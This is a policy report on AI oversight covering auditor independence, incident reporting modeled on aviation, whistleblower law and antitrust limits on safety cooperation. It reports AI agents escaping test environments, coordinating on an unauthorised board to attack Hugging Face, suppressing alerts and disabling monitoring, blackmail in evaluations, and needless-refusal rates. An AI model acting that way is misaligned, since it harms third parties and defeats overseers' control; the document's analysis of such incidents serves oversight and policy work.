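### Who pays the auditor

An auditor hired by a developer has a reason to keep the developer happy. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want to keep working with them. An auditor can give in to this pressure without lying, by accepting a narrow set of questions, describing a worrying result mildly or agreeing to a deadline that leaves no time for difficult tests.

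METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how dependent an outside investigator can become on the company whose models it is investigating. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. The model METR used for the analysis came from the same family as those that took part in the attack. This need not have affected METR's conclusions, but a company could refuse such help in a future investigation.

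The November report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. The developer would still pay, but it could not choose the most lenient firm or threaten to replace a strict one. The state could also add a surcharge to audit fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. If such a cluster gave auditors computing power, they would depend less on the companies they assess.

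Good evidence for this remedy comes from another field. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues instead randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

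The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of assignment. Pollution measurements are also far easier to repeat than judgements about whether a model is dangerous. If California assigned auditors without checking their work, it should expect a smaller improvement than the experiment found.

Assigning auditors would not remove every conflict of interest either, because few people have the necessary skills and they often change employers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led California's 2025 working group and helped to write the Carnegie study, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. One of the study's advisers has moved to OpenAI, and another contributor works for the emergency services office. Such moves can spread expertise, but an auditor who hopes to join a developer may assess it leniently, whoever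 assigned the audit. A waiting period before auditors can work for a company they have assessed would help, but it would make auditors harder to recruit.

### Cost and the advantage of large firms

Critics of SB 1047 feared that it would stifle innovation and harm open-source developers. Compliance requires lawyers, testers and managers, and a large company can afford them more easily than a small one can. Established companies may also influence the standards so that their own methods become the official ones.

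SB 53 addresses much of this by exempting smaller companies from its most demanding duties. It also lets a developer meet its publication duties through the safety document it may already release with a model. Compulsory audits would cost more. The $400,000 of computing for METR's investigation gives some idea of the scale, although the investigation was unusual and the figure excludes staff. Still, $400,000 is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 classes as large.

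Under the revenue exemption, a start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could train a frontier model without having to publish a framework or submit summaries of internal risks. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need another law. A revenue threshold protects competition but is a poor measure of danger. Legislators could instead exempt small companies from fees and paperwork while keeping the core safety duties for any developer with a sufficiently powerful model.

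### State laws and a national one

Companies also complain about a patchwork of state rules, and the rules do differ. A developer might have 15 days to report an incident in California and three in New York, with different definitions of what counts as an incident. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and President Trump later signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws.

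California's 2025 working group argued that carefully targeted state regulation could reduce the compliance burden. New York's decision to model its law on SB 53 partly supports this, since a company can reuse much of its compliance work for both laws. The Illinois audits and California's November proposals are evidence against it, because each state that strengthens its law moves away from the shared model.

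Proposals for a national law include the FRONTIER Act, which has July and November 2026 versions, and a bill drafted by Anthropic. The main points to compare are what triggers the duties, who may halt a model, and whether the federal law would override state laws.

A trigger based on computing power lets a developer know before training whether the law will apply. But training methods keep improving, so a newer model trained with less computing power than a fixed limit can match an older one that exceeded it. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 kept a computing threshold but told the state's technology department to recommend updates every year. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would follow the risk more closely, but someone, often the developer, would have to test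 the model to find out whether the law applied.

The power to halt a model could belong to the developer, an official or a court. A developer can act fastest but loses money by halting its own model. Requiring a court's approval first protects companies from mistaken or politically motivated orders, but the delay could be dangerous. California's proposal lets officials act first and has a judge review the order later. That seems reasonable for emergencies if the review is quick, while ordinary disagreements about a model's safety can wait for a hearing.

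The effect of overriding state law depends on how strong the federal rules are. Congress could set a minimum and let states add to it, or it could set one standard and forbid anything stricter. Companies would prefer the certainty of a single standard, but if Congress copied SB 53 and overrode the states, it could cancel the audits in Illinois and block California's November proposals. ARI opposes using SB 53 as the federal standard because it lacks verification.

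SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The state's emergency services office can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict. Congress could extend this option to audits, so that one assessment by an approved verifier would satisfy every state.

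## Reporting accidents and protecting those who speak up: aviation and the AI incidents of 2026

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those of other airlines.

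In response, the United States created its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which gathers accounts of mistakes and hazards, mostly from events in which nobody was hurt. SB 53 does not cover most AI events of that kind.

### How a report becomes a warning

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for most of the system, but the space agency NASA runs it. The FAA realised that pilots were unlikely to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA could not punish anyone, and it wanted the data for its own research on human error, as NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* explains.

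The FAA's guidance, FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), sets out the procedure:

1. Someone sends NASA a report, on paper or online. Anyone may do so, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators.
2. NASA screens it. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the FAA, with the names still attached. NASA keeps all other reports confidential.
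3. An analyst can contact the reporter with questions, using a strip on the form that holds the person's details. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy.
4. NASA deletes anything else that might identify the reporter or other people in the account.
5. NASA sends out the lessons. If a hazard needs fixing, it alerts an organisation with the authority to act.

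NASA also puts selected reports in a public database, carries out studies for the FAA and other agencies, and publishes a monthly newsletter of pilots' own accounts.

The FAA gives people two kinds of protection. It promises never to ask NASA who filed a report, and a federal regulation forbids it to use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. It also waives penalties for some people who report. Suppose a pilot enters a runway without permission and a controller tells the FAA. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

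- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the time when he or she should have noticed it.

The pilot uses the stamped strip to prove the last point. The waiver gives people a selfish reason to report, but it covers only the FAA's penalties and does not protect reckless conduct.

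Many airlines also run their own reporting programmes, in which the FAA gives pilots limited immunity. NASA thinks these programmes can collect details that pilots might not send to a national system. It also warns that fear of lawsuits can distort an internal investigation, and that a company may suppress a finding that would embarrass it or help a competitor. Unless the company shares its reports, other airlines learn nothing, as happened before the TWA crash. AI developers rely almost entirely on internal programmes of this kind.

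### Whether reporting prevents accidents

NASA has received over 2.3 million reports since 1976 and now usually gets more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846, just over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports, so it has to collect many reports to find the few that call for urgent action.

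Some of those reports contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential activity at critical stages of a flight, and to early work on collision-warning equipment. But NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same fifty years, and there is no similar country without a reporting system to compare with. The reports are also not a representative sample of events. If reports about one airport double, the airport may have become more dangerous or its pilots more willing to report.

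Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, found that American airlines between 1990 and 2007 improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses that were obviously dangerous. The airlines did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. The study did not test NASA's reporting system, but it suggests that collecting reports achieves little unless someone can recognise which ones describe serious danger.

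Even a clear pattern may not lead to action. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in just over three years. *Near Misses are Crystal Balls*, by ThinkReliability, a company that sells accident-analysis services, describes those years as a series of wasted chances to act. According to *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, many reports only remind an operator of hazards that it already understands but finds hard to avoid, and the money spent on collecting them might instead pay for other safety improvements.

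Aviation therefore offers good evidence that people will report their mistakes when they trust the recipient, and weaker evidence about how many lives those reports save. Pierobon writes in *Trusting the Process* (2026) that voluntary reporting works only if people believe it will lead to a meaningful response.

### The Hugging Face breach

AI has nothing like NASA's reporting system, so the public learned of the 2026 incidents from the victims, the developers and, later, the courts. The best documented is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

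| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | During OpenAI's tests of hacking ability, its agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, which it has reported to the police, without knowing who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 29 July | OpenAI says that METR and Redwood Research will examine how the models behaved |
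| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and the outside investigators publish theirs |
| September | California's attorney general opens a formal investigation and subpoenas OpenAI |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself. Its notice described an attack "by an autonomous AI agent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified the source of the attack partly by chance. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI had investigated internally and asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials, then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

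Once OpenAI knew, it told the public within about a day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI later corrected its first report and added details, such as its models' limited use of four accounts on other companies' services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes do not mean public reporting failed, since readers can follow a dated correction, though changing the report without saying so would have been a failure.

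OpenAI did much worse before the attack. Its technical report shows that it missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, NPR reported. These signs resembled the United crew's near miss, except that OpenAI both received the warnings and had the accident. Outsiders do not know how alarming the signs looked at the time. If each looked like a minor fault in a test, OpenAI's response would fit the pattern Madsen and colleagues found among airlines.

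OpenAI lost time and money because of the breach. It paused some training, and the European Commission and a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information. Hugging Face had to respond to an attack it had done nothing to provoke.

### An investigation by invitation

The NTSB investigates air crashes whether or not the airline wants it to, and it can compel witnesses and documents. OpenAI itself commissioned the outside inquiry that followed the Hugging Face breach, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and looked at events between 26 June and 13 July.

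They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. These details are much more useful to other developers than knowing only that a breach occurred, because any company that tests agents in large groups can check its own records for the same behaviour.

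The investigators wrote that, apart from omissions they pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This assurance is valuable, and many internal investigations offer nothing like it. But OpenAI still decided whether there would be an inquiry, and another company could refuse one or invite someone less demanding.

METR afterwards called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, the questions METR wants answered include which safeguards were active, whether agents tried to deceive people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants to know whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with the cause. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests narrower early ones to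 establish the basic facts. Aviation investigators similarly publish a preliminary report long before their final one.

### The other incidents of 2026

Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI did. A victim that does not notice an intrusion depends on the developer to tell it, which can take a long time. In a case involving Australia's Medicare portal, the Australian government received notice only months after the event.

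On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models. They happened during tests dating back as far as April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Meta has also said that its AI systems got into places they should not have, and the EU's technology commissioner has mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind. These admissions came from competitors of OpenAI that might have preferred to let it take all the blame, which is a point in favour of voluntary disclosure. They also came after OpenAI had made such admissions more normal and regulators had begun to ask about the problem.

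If someone had noticed the first of Anthropic's incidents in April and sent a short, anonymous account to every developer through a shared system, the others would have had about three months to check their own tests for the same weakness before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI might still have missed the problem, since it did not act on its own warning signs.

Most developers could probably also learn something from a brief description of each of the at least 80 losses of control that OpenAI has acknowledged to California, even if few of them caused damage. The state complains that it has received little detail about them, and other companies know even less.

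### Does a lawsuit discourage candour?

California's suit draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. In its complaint, the state cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and research OpenAI published a month later showing that more capable models are harder to supervise (the Associated Press describes both passages). A lawyer at another AI company might read this and advise researchers to write less. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, expected this problem and a worse one, that a company required to disclose its test results may test less thoroughly so that it has less to disclose.

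There are good replies to this worry. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew about its own role, so silence would not have kept the event secret for long. The state is also suing partly because it thinks OpenAI told the public and investigators too little. It alleges that the company reassured the public about strict controls while missing signs that agents had escaped. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted messages. If these claims are right, the suit would punish OpenAI more for concealing information than for disclosing it, but no court has tested them, and OpenAI says it has shared information constructively.

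Aviation's rules would not have protected OpenAI either. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached, and the FAA can still act on evidence from other sources. A break-in at another company that lasted more than two days looks more like an accident than a near miss. Many of the other 80 or so incidents may have been more like near misses. Fear of a lawsuit could do real harm here by discouraging disclosure, because nobody outside OpenAI would have known about these incidents if the company had not told the attorney general.

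A legislature could treat the two kinds of event differently. It could bar prosecutors from using a company's report of a near miss as evidence against it, provided the report was prompt and complete, but let them prove the same facts from other records. It could deny this protection to companies that report late, hide facts or let the same failure happen again. Victims could still sue for the damage they suffered. A careless company might abuse such a rule by reporting everything to protect itself. The FAA limits that abuse by giving its waiver only to people without a recent violation, but every large AI developer would probably fail that condition soon. A legislature would therefore need a different limit, perhaps a requirement to fix the cause by a set date.

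### What happened to employees who spoke up

A company can report only what its staff notice and are willing to mention. California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. That accusation is unproven, but OpenAI has restricted criticism by former employees before. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed, and anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI then removed the terms and released former employees from them.

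The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up such agreements, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

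SB 53 dealt with part of this gap, and a bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would deal with more of it.

| | SB 53 (in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they can disclose | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond properly to a specific danger |
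| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Federal authorities, Congress, or managers inside the company |
| What they can win | Court orders against retaliation, and legal costs | Their job back, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send any employee who files a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it, and brief their directors every three months. The updates matter because, as Pierobon says, people who never hear what happened to a report may not file another. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

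SB 53's main weakness is its narrow coverage. A software engineer who maintains the computers on which a developer tests its models might notice that an agent has reached the internet. If safety is not part of the engineer's job, SB 53's protections may not apply. Even if they do, the engineer must have reasonable cause to think that the danger meets the law's high threshold for a catastrophic risk, and one strange connection would rarely be enough. An older California law protects all employees who report what they believe to be a crime, which may help if the agent has broken into someone else's system. The governor's panel recommended in November that the state extend its AI protections to contractors and former employees, CalMatters reported.

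The federal bill would protect this engineer more clearly, since it covers everyone who works for an AI company and does not require the danger to be catastrophic. Employees could not sign away its protections, so an agreement like OpenAI's 2024 one could not stop them from warning the authorities. They would have six years to bring a claim, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would not reward whistleblowers, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission can reward people who report securities fraud. Double back pay may also be poor compensation for an employee whose shares are worth far more than their salary.

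Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

Both measures address a different situation from NASA's system. A pilot who writes to NASA is usually describing a personal mistake or an ordinary hazard, and mainly fears a penalty from the regulator. An AI employee who goes to the attorney general is accusing their employer and risking their career. People will do that only when they are very worried, so whistleblower laws produce a few serious warnings and cannot replace routine reports of minor problems.

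### A reporting system for AI developers

In 2024, Kolt and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, universities and think tanks, proposed a system for this routine flow. They noted that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covered only actual harm from systems already in use, not near misses.

Under their proposal, developers would report three kinds of information. Only governments would receive details of how developers build and use their models, including current and planned training. Governments, the other participating developers and independent experts would receive information about risks and harm, including test results, accidents, near misses and signs of dangerous abilities. The same three groups would receive information about safeguards, including any failures. After an event like the Hugging Face attack, the other developers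 would learn how the agents had behaved and which safeguards had failed, but not how OpenAI had trained the model.

Kolt and colleagues accept that the categories overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is a safeguard and also improves the product, and they offer no exact rule for deciding whether rivals should see it. Sensitive reports could also help criminals if leaked, so a government receiving them would need good security as well as staff who could understand them.

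To persuade companies to take part, the proposal would let only developers that contribute reports read those of others. Developers would also pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. Rivals and outside experts would see some reports without the company's name, while governments would know who had filed them. If a government made reporting compulsory, it could protect companies from liability arising from taking part and punish those that filed false reports.

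In terms of Askell and colleagues' cooperation factors, reciprocity makes defecting less attractive because a company that stays out loses its rivals' warnings. This works best if the warnings are valuable. A leading developer might think it has little to learn from the others, although the incidents of 2026 suggest that the leading developers had much the same problems.

Some parts of the proposal now exist:

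| Part of the proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Development details for governments | California receives summaries of the risks of models in internal use. President Trump revoked a broader federal requirement in January 2025 |
| Accident reports for governments | Compulsory in California and the EU, mainly for serious events |
| Near-miss reports | Signatories of the EU code describe related near misses when they analyse a serious incident |
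| Exchange between developers | Members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities |
| Access for independent experts | By invitation, as at OpenAI |
| Reports without names | California will publish anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
| Protection from liability | Signatories of the EU code do not admit wrongdoing by reporting. SB 53 has no general protection for companies that report |
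| Deposits | None |

Governments have thus built most of the channel for reporting serious accidents but little of the one for near misses, which supplies most of aviation's reports. A new body could fill this gap without waiting for the rest of the proposal. Like NASA, it would need technical staff and must have no power to punish. That rules out an attorney general's office and makes a public research institute a better candidate. The body could accept reports from individual engineers as well as companies.

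It could not copy NASA's methods exactly. Removing a pilot's name protects the pilot's identity because thousands of other pilots fly similar aircraft into the same airports. Only about a dozen companies train frontier models, and a colleague could often guess who had written about a particular test. The staff might have to combine several reports before publishing, or describe only the type of failure and how to check for it, and this would delay some warnings. AI engineers also have no licence to lose, so a waiver like the FAA's would offer them nothing. They would need protection from their employers instead, which many of them still lack under SB 53.

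## Competing companies testing each other's models, and competition law

Rival developers can also look for problems in each other's models before anything goes wrong. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August.

### How the exercise worked

Each company tested models the other had already released, using the online service that outside programmers use. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the filters that normally screen requests and answers, which would otherwise have interfered with the tests. They also showed each other their results before publication to catch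 misunderstandings.

OpenAI mostly used fixed sets of questions and staged tasks. In one test, it gave the models 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised forms, such as a request rephrased as a question about history. In another, it placed the models in 13 situations that could prompt them to deceive, such as an impossible programming task, and ran each one 100 times. Anthropic had a version of Claude invent scenarios, play the user and hold more than 1,000 long conversations with the models. Claude also scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging.

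| Tester | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 got perfect scores |
| OpenAI | Refusing disguised harmful requests | The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
| OpenAI | Answering factual questions without web access | The Claude models declined up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
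| OpenAI | Deception in staged situations | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, with almost no difference between the companies overall |
| Anthropic | Helping with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped; o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Anthropic | Needless refusals | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic | Blackmail in a fictional company | 9% of runs for o3, 1% for o4-mini |
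| Anthropic | Flattering users or agreeing too readily | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree |

The most worrying result of Anthropic's tests was that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with background instructions that encouraged cooperation, often gave detailed help to simulated users who wanted to make drugs or bombs or plan attacks. A simple request was usually enough. Anthropic did not test OpenAI's filters, which might have stopped many of these answers in practice.

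The numbers aren't a sound basis for ranking the two companies, because each built its tests around its own models. Anthropic had to change the blackmail scenario for o3 and o4-mini, so their results aren't comparable with those of the other models. It also gave models tools in a format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI's automatic grader sometimes marked Claude down for steering a user towards something harmless instead of bluntly refusing.

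Both companies described what they learned about their own models only in general terms. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched its existing research priorities. It also valued being tested on less conventional behaviour, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its models and ways to improve its tests. The exercise is better evidence that rivals can cooperate than that their testing will find serious dangers a developer has missed.

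Another limit is that the companies tested only public models, as Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. A rival's warning then comes too late to affect the release, and the most dangerous systems may not be public. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 95% of the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 ran on an internal research model, which even a perfect test of OpenAI's public models would not have covered.

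Anthropic expected such close coordination to remain a small part of its testing, because it takes a lot of organising and requires expertise in unfamiliar models. It thought publishing tests for anyone to use would often work better, but a developer can train a model to pass published tests.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, offers a more regular channel. Felstead lists six members in 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That March, they announced an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The forum also runs a fund for independent safety research.

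The exchange is voluntary, and Felstead found very few public details about how it works. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether members send useful warnings, or how quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belonged to the forum in 2025 and all had incidents in 2026, but it is unclear whether any of them used the exchange to warn the others. Developers outside the forum, such as xAI in 2025, have no right to the warnings.

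### What competition law forbids

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less. In the United States, the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Customers, rivals and state governments can sue, and a private claimant who wins can receive three times the loss.

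Safety alone may not justify cooperation between competitors under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that the rule of reason does not let a court decide that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would therefore have to show that their cooperation helped competition, for example by producing a more reliable product that customers wanted.

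The European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". But it allows an agreement if the companies prove that it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough of it in place. The ban also covers informal coordination. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports a senior Commission official's view that evidence of concerted practices or information exchange is enough, without a formal agreement. The official was discussing pricing software, but the same treaty rule applies to AI developers.

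A 2021 case shows which kinds of cooperation between competitors the European Commission accepts and which it punishes. It fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation, including agreeing on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

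These rules probably lead to the following results for AI developers:

| What rivals do | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident data | Low risk if they share only technical facts | Low risk on the same condition |
| Share safety methods | Usually lawful | Usually lawful if each company stays free to do its own research |
| Pool computing power for safety tests | Probably lawful as joint research | Probably lawful, but the largest developers may need to justify it individually |
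| Set common standards | Courts weigh the benefits against the harm | Usually lawful if anyone can take part and nobody has to adopt the standard |
| Agree to pause | High risk; a court may condemn it automatically | High risk, because it limits technical development |

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives joint research and standard-setting extra protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to them, and participants that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks the act probably covers jointly designed tests and the exchange of technical benchmarks. He does not analyse pooled computing power separately, but the act's definition of a joint venture includes running shared facilities.

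The EU automatically exempts joint research between competitors from competition law, but only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. The leading AI developers together would probably exceed that.

Sharing this information becomes riskier if it reveals commercial plans. Suppose Anthropic tells Google that a trick gets past the safeguards on Anthropic's model. Google can check its own model for the same weakness, but it still has to guess what Anthropic will sell next. If Anthropic adds that it will delay its next model until March to fix the problem, Google knows it can take its time too. The delay may be good for safety, but telling Google about it has reduced the pressure to compete.

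### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a way for developers to stop work together when one of them discovers a danger. Felstead summarises its five steps:

1. Testers check models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, and does not publish related research.
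3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability, and the developers put safeguards in place.
5. Each developer resumes work only when it meets stated safety thresholds.

For example, if one company's model proved able to disable hospital computers, all the companies would stop work on comparable models until they knew how to prevent this. The first company would lose less by reporting the danger than if it had to stop alone, so the scheme lowers what Askell and colleagues call the company's exposure.

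Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ in what makes the developers pause. Felstead tested each against the Sherman Act.

| Version | What makes developers pause | American competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure; nobody has promised anything | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers, with a third party running the tests | Considerable risk, because it limits what they produce |
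| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when one fails | Still risky, though independent and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | Obeying it breaks no competition law |

The mutual auditor may not avoid the competition-law problem, even though no developer signs anything with a rival. One company's failed test would still stop another company's work, and American courts can treat separate contracts with a middleman as one agreement if the rivals understood that they were all joining the same plan.

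The voluntary version is lawful but weak, because a developer that pauses has no assurance that the others will follow. The contract would give that assurance, but it is the option most likely to be illegal. A legal requirement would give the assurance lawfully, but a government has to impose it, and it binds only developers within that government's jurisdiction.

Each of the 2026 pauses described earlier was one company's decision about its own work, so they raised little difficulty under competition law. A company should be more careful about announcing that it will pause if its rivals do. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition authorities, acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Valassis had used a call with investors to invite its main rival to end a price war, and the FTC acted even though the rival had not agreed to anything.

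OpenAI's charter raises a related problem because it promises that if a careful, well-intentioned project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead thinks OpenAI could probably stop competing without anyone's agreement, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and that consent might turn the arrangement into an agreement to restrict output.

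### Proposals to change the rules

Felstead thinks American law already allows most safety cooperation, but that uncertainty puts companies off. He discusses four remedies:

- **A wider research law.** The 1993 act does not protect agreements to restrict output. Congress could add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.
- **An exemption for sharing information.** A 2015 law lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking competition law. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would do the same for the risks of frontier models.
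- **New guidelines.** In December 2024 the FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew guidelines on cooperation between competitors that dated from 2000. The old version had "safety zones", for example for companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. A new one could include a safe harbour for AI safety research, meaning a category of cooperation that the agencies promise not to challenge.
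- **A review in advance.** Companies can describe a plan to the Department of Justice, which may say that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. The answer does not bind it later.

The guidelines and the advance review need no new law, so they would be quicker. But they only show companies how federal officials intend to act, and customers could still sue. Only Congress can create an exemption that binds the courts.

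Governments could also convene the discussions themselves. Felstead leaves this for future work, but mentions a promising tool, section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence and gives the companies a legal defence against competition claims. An official could chair the meetings and keep a record, which would make it harder for the companies to discuss prices.

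### What officials and courts have heard since September

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down together and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The exemption would go much further than the waiver, because most conversations about safety are probably lawful already, while a joint slowdown probably isn't.

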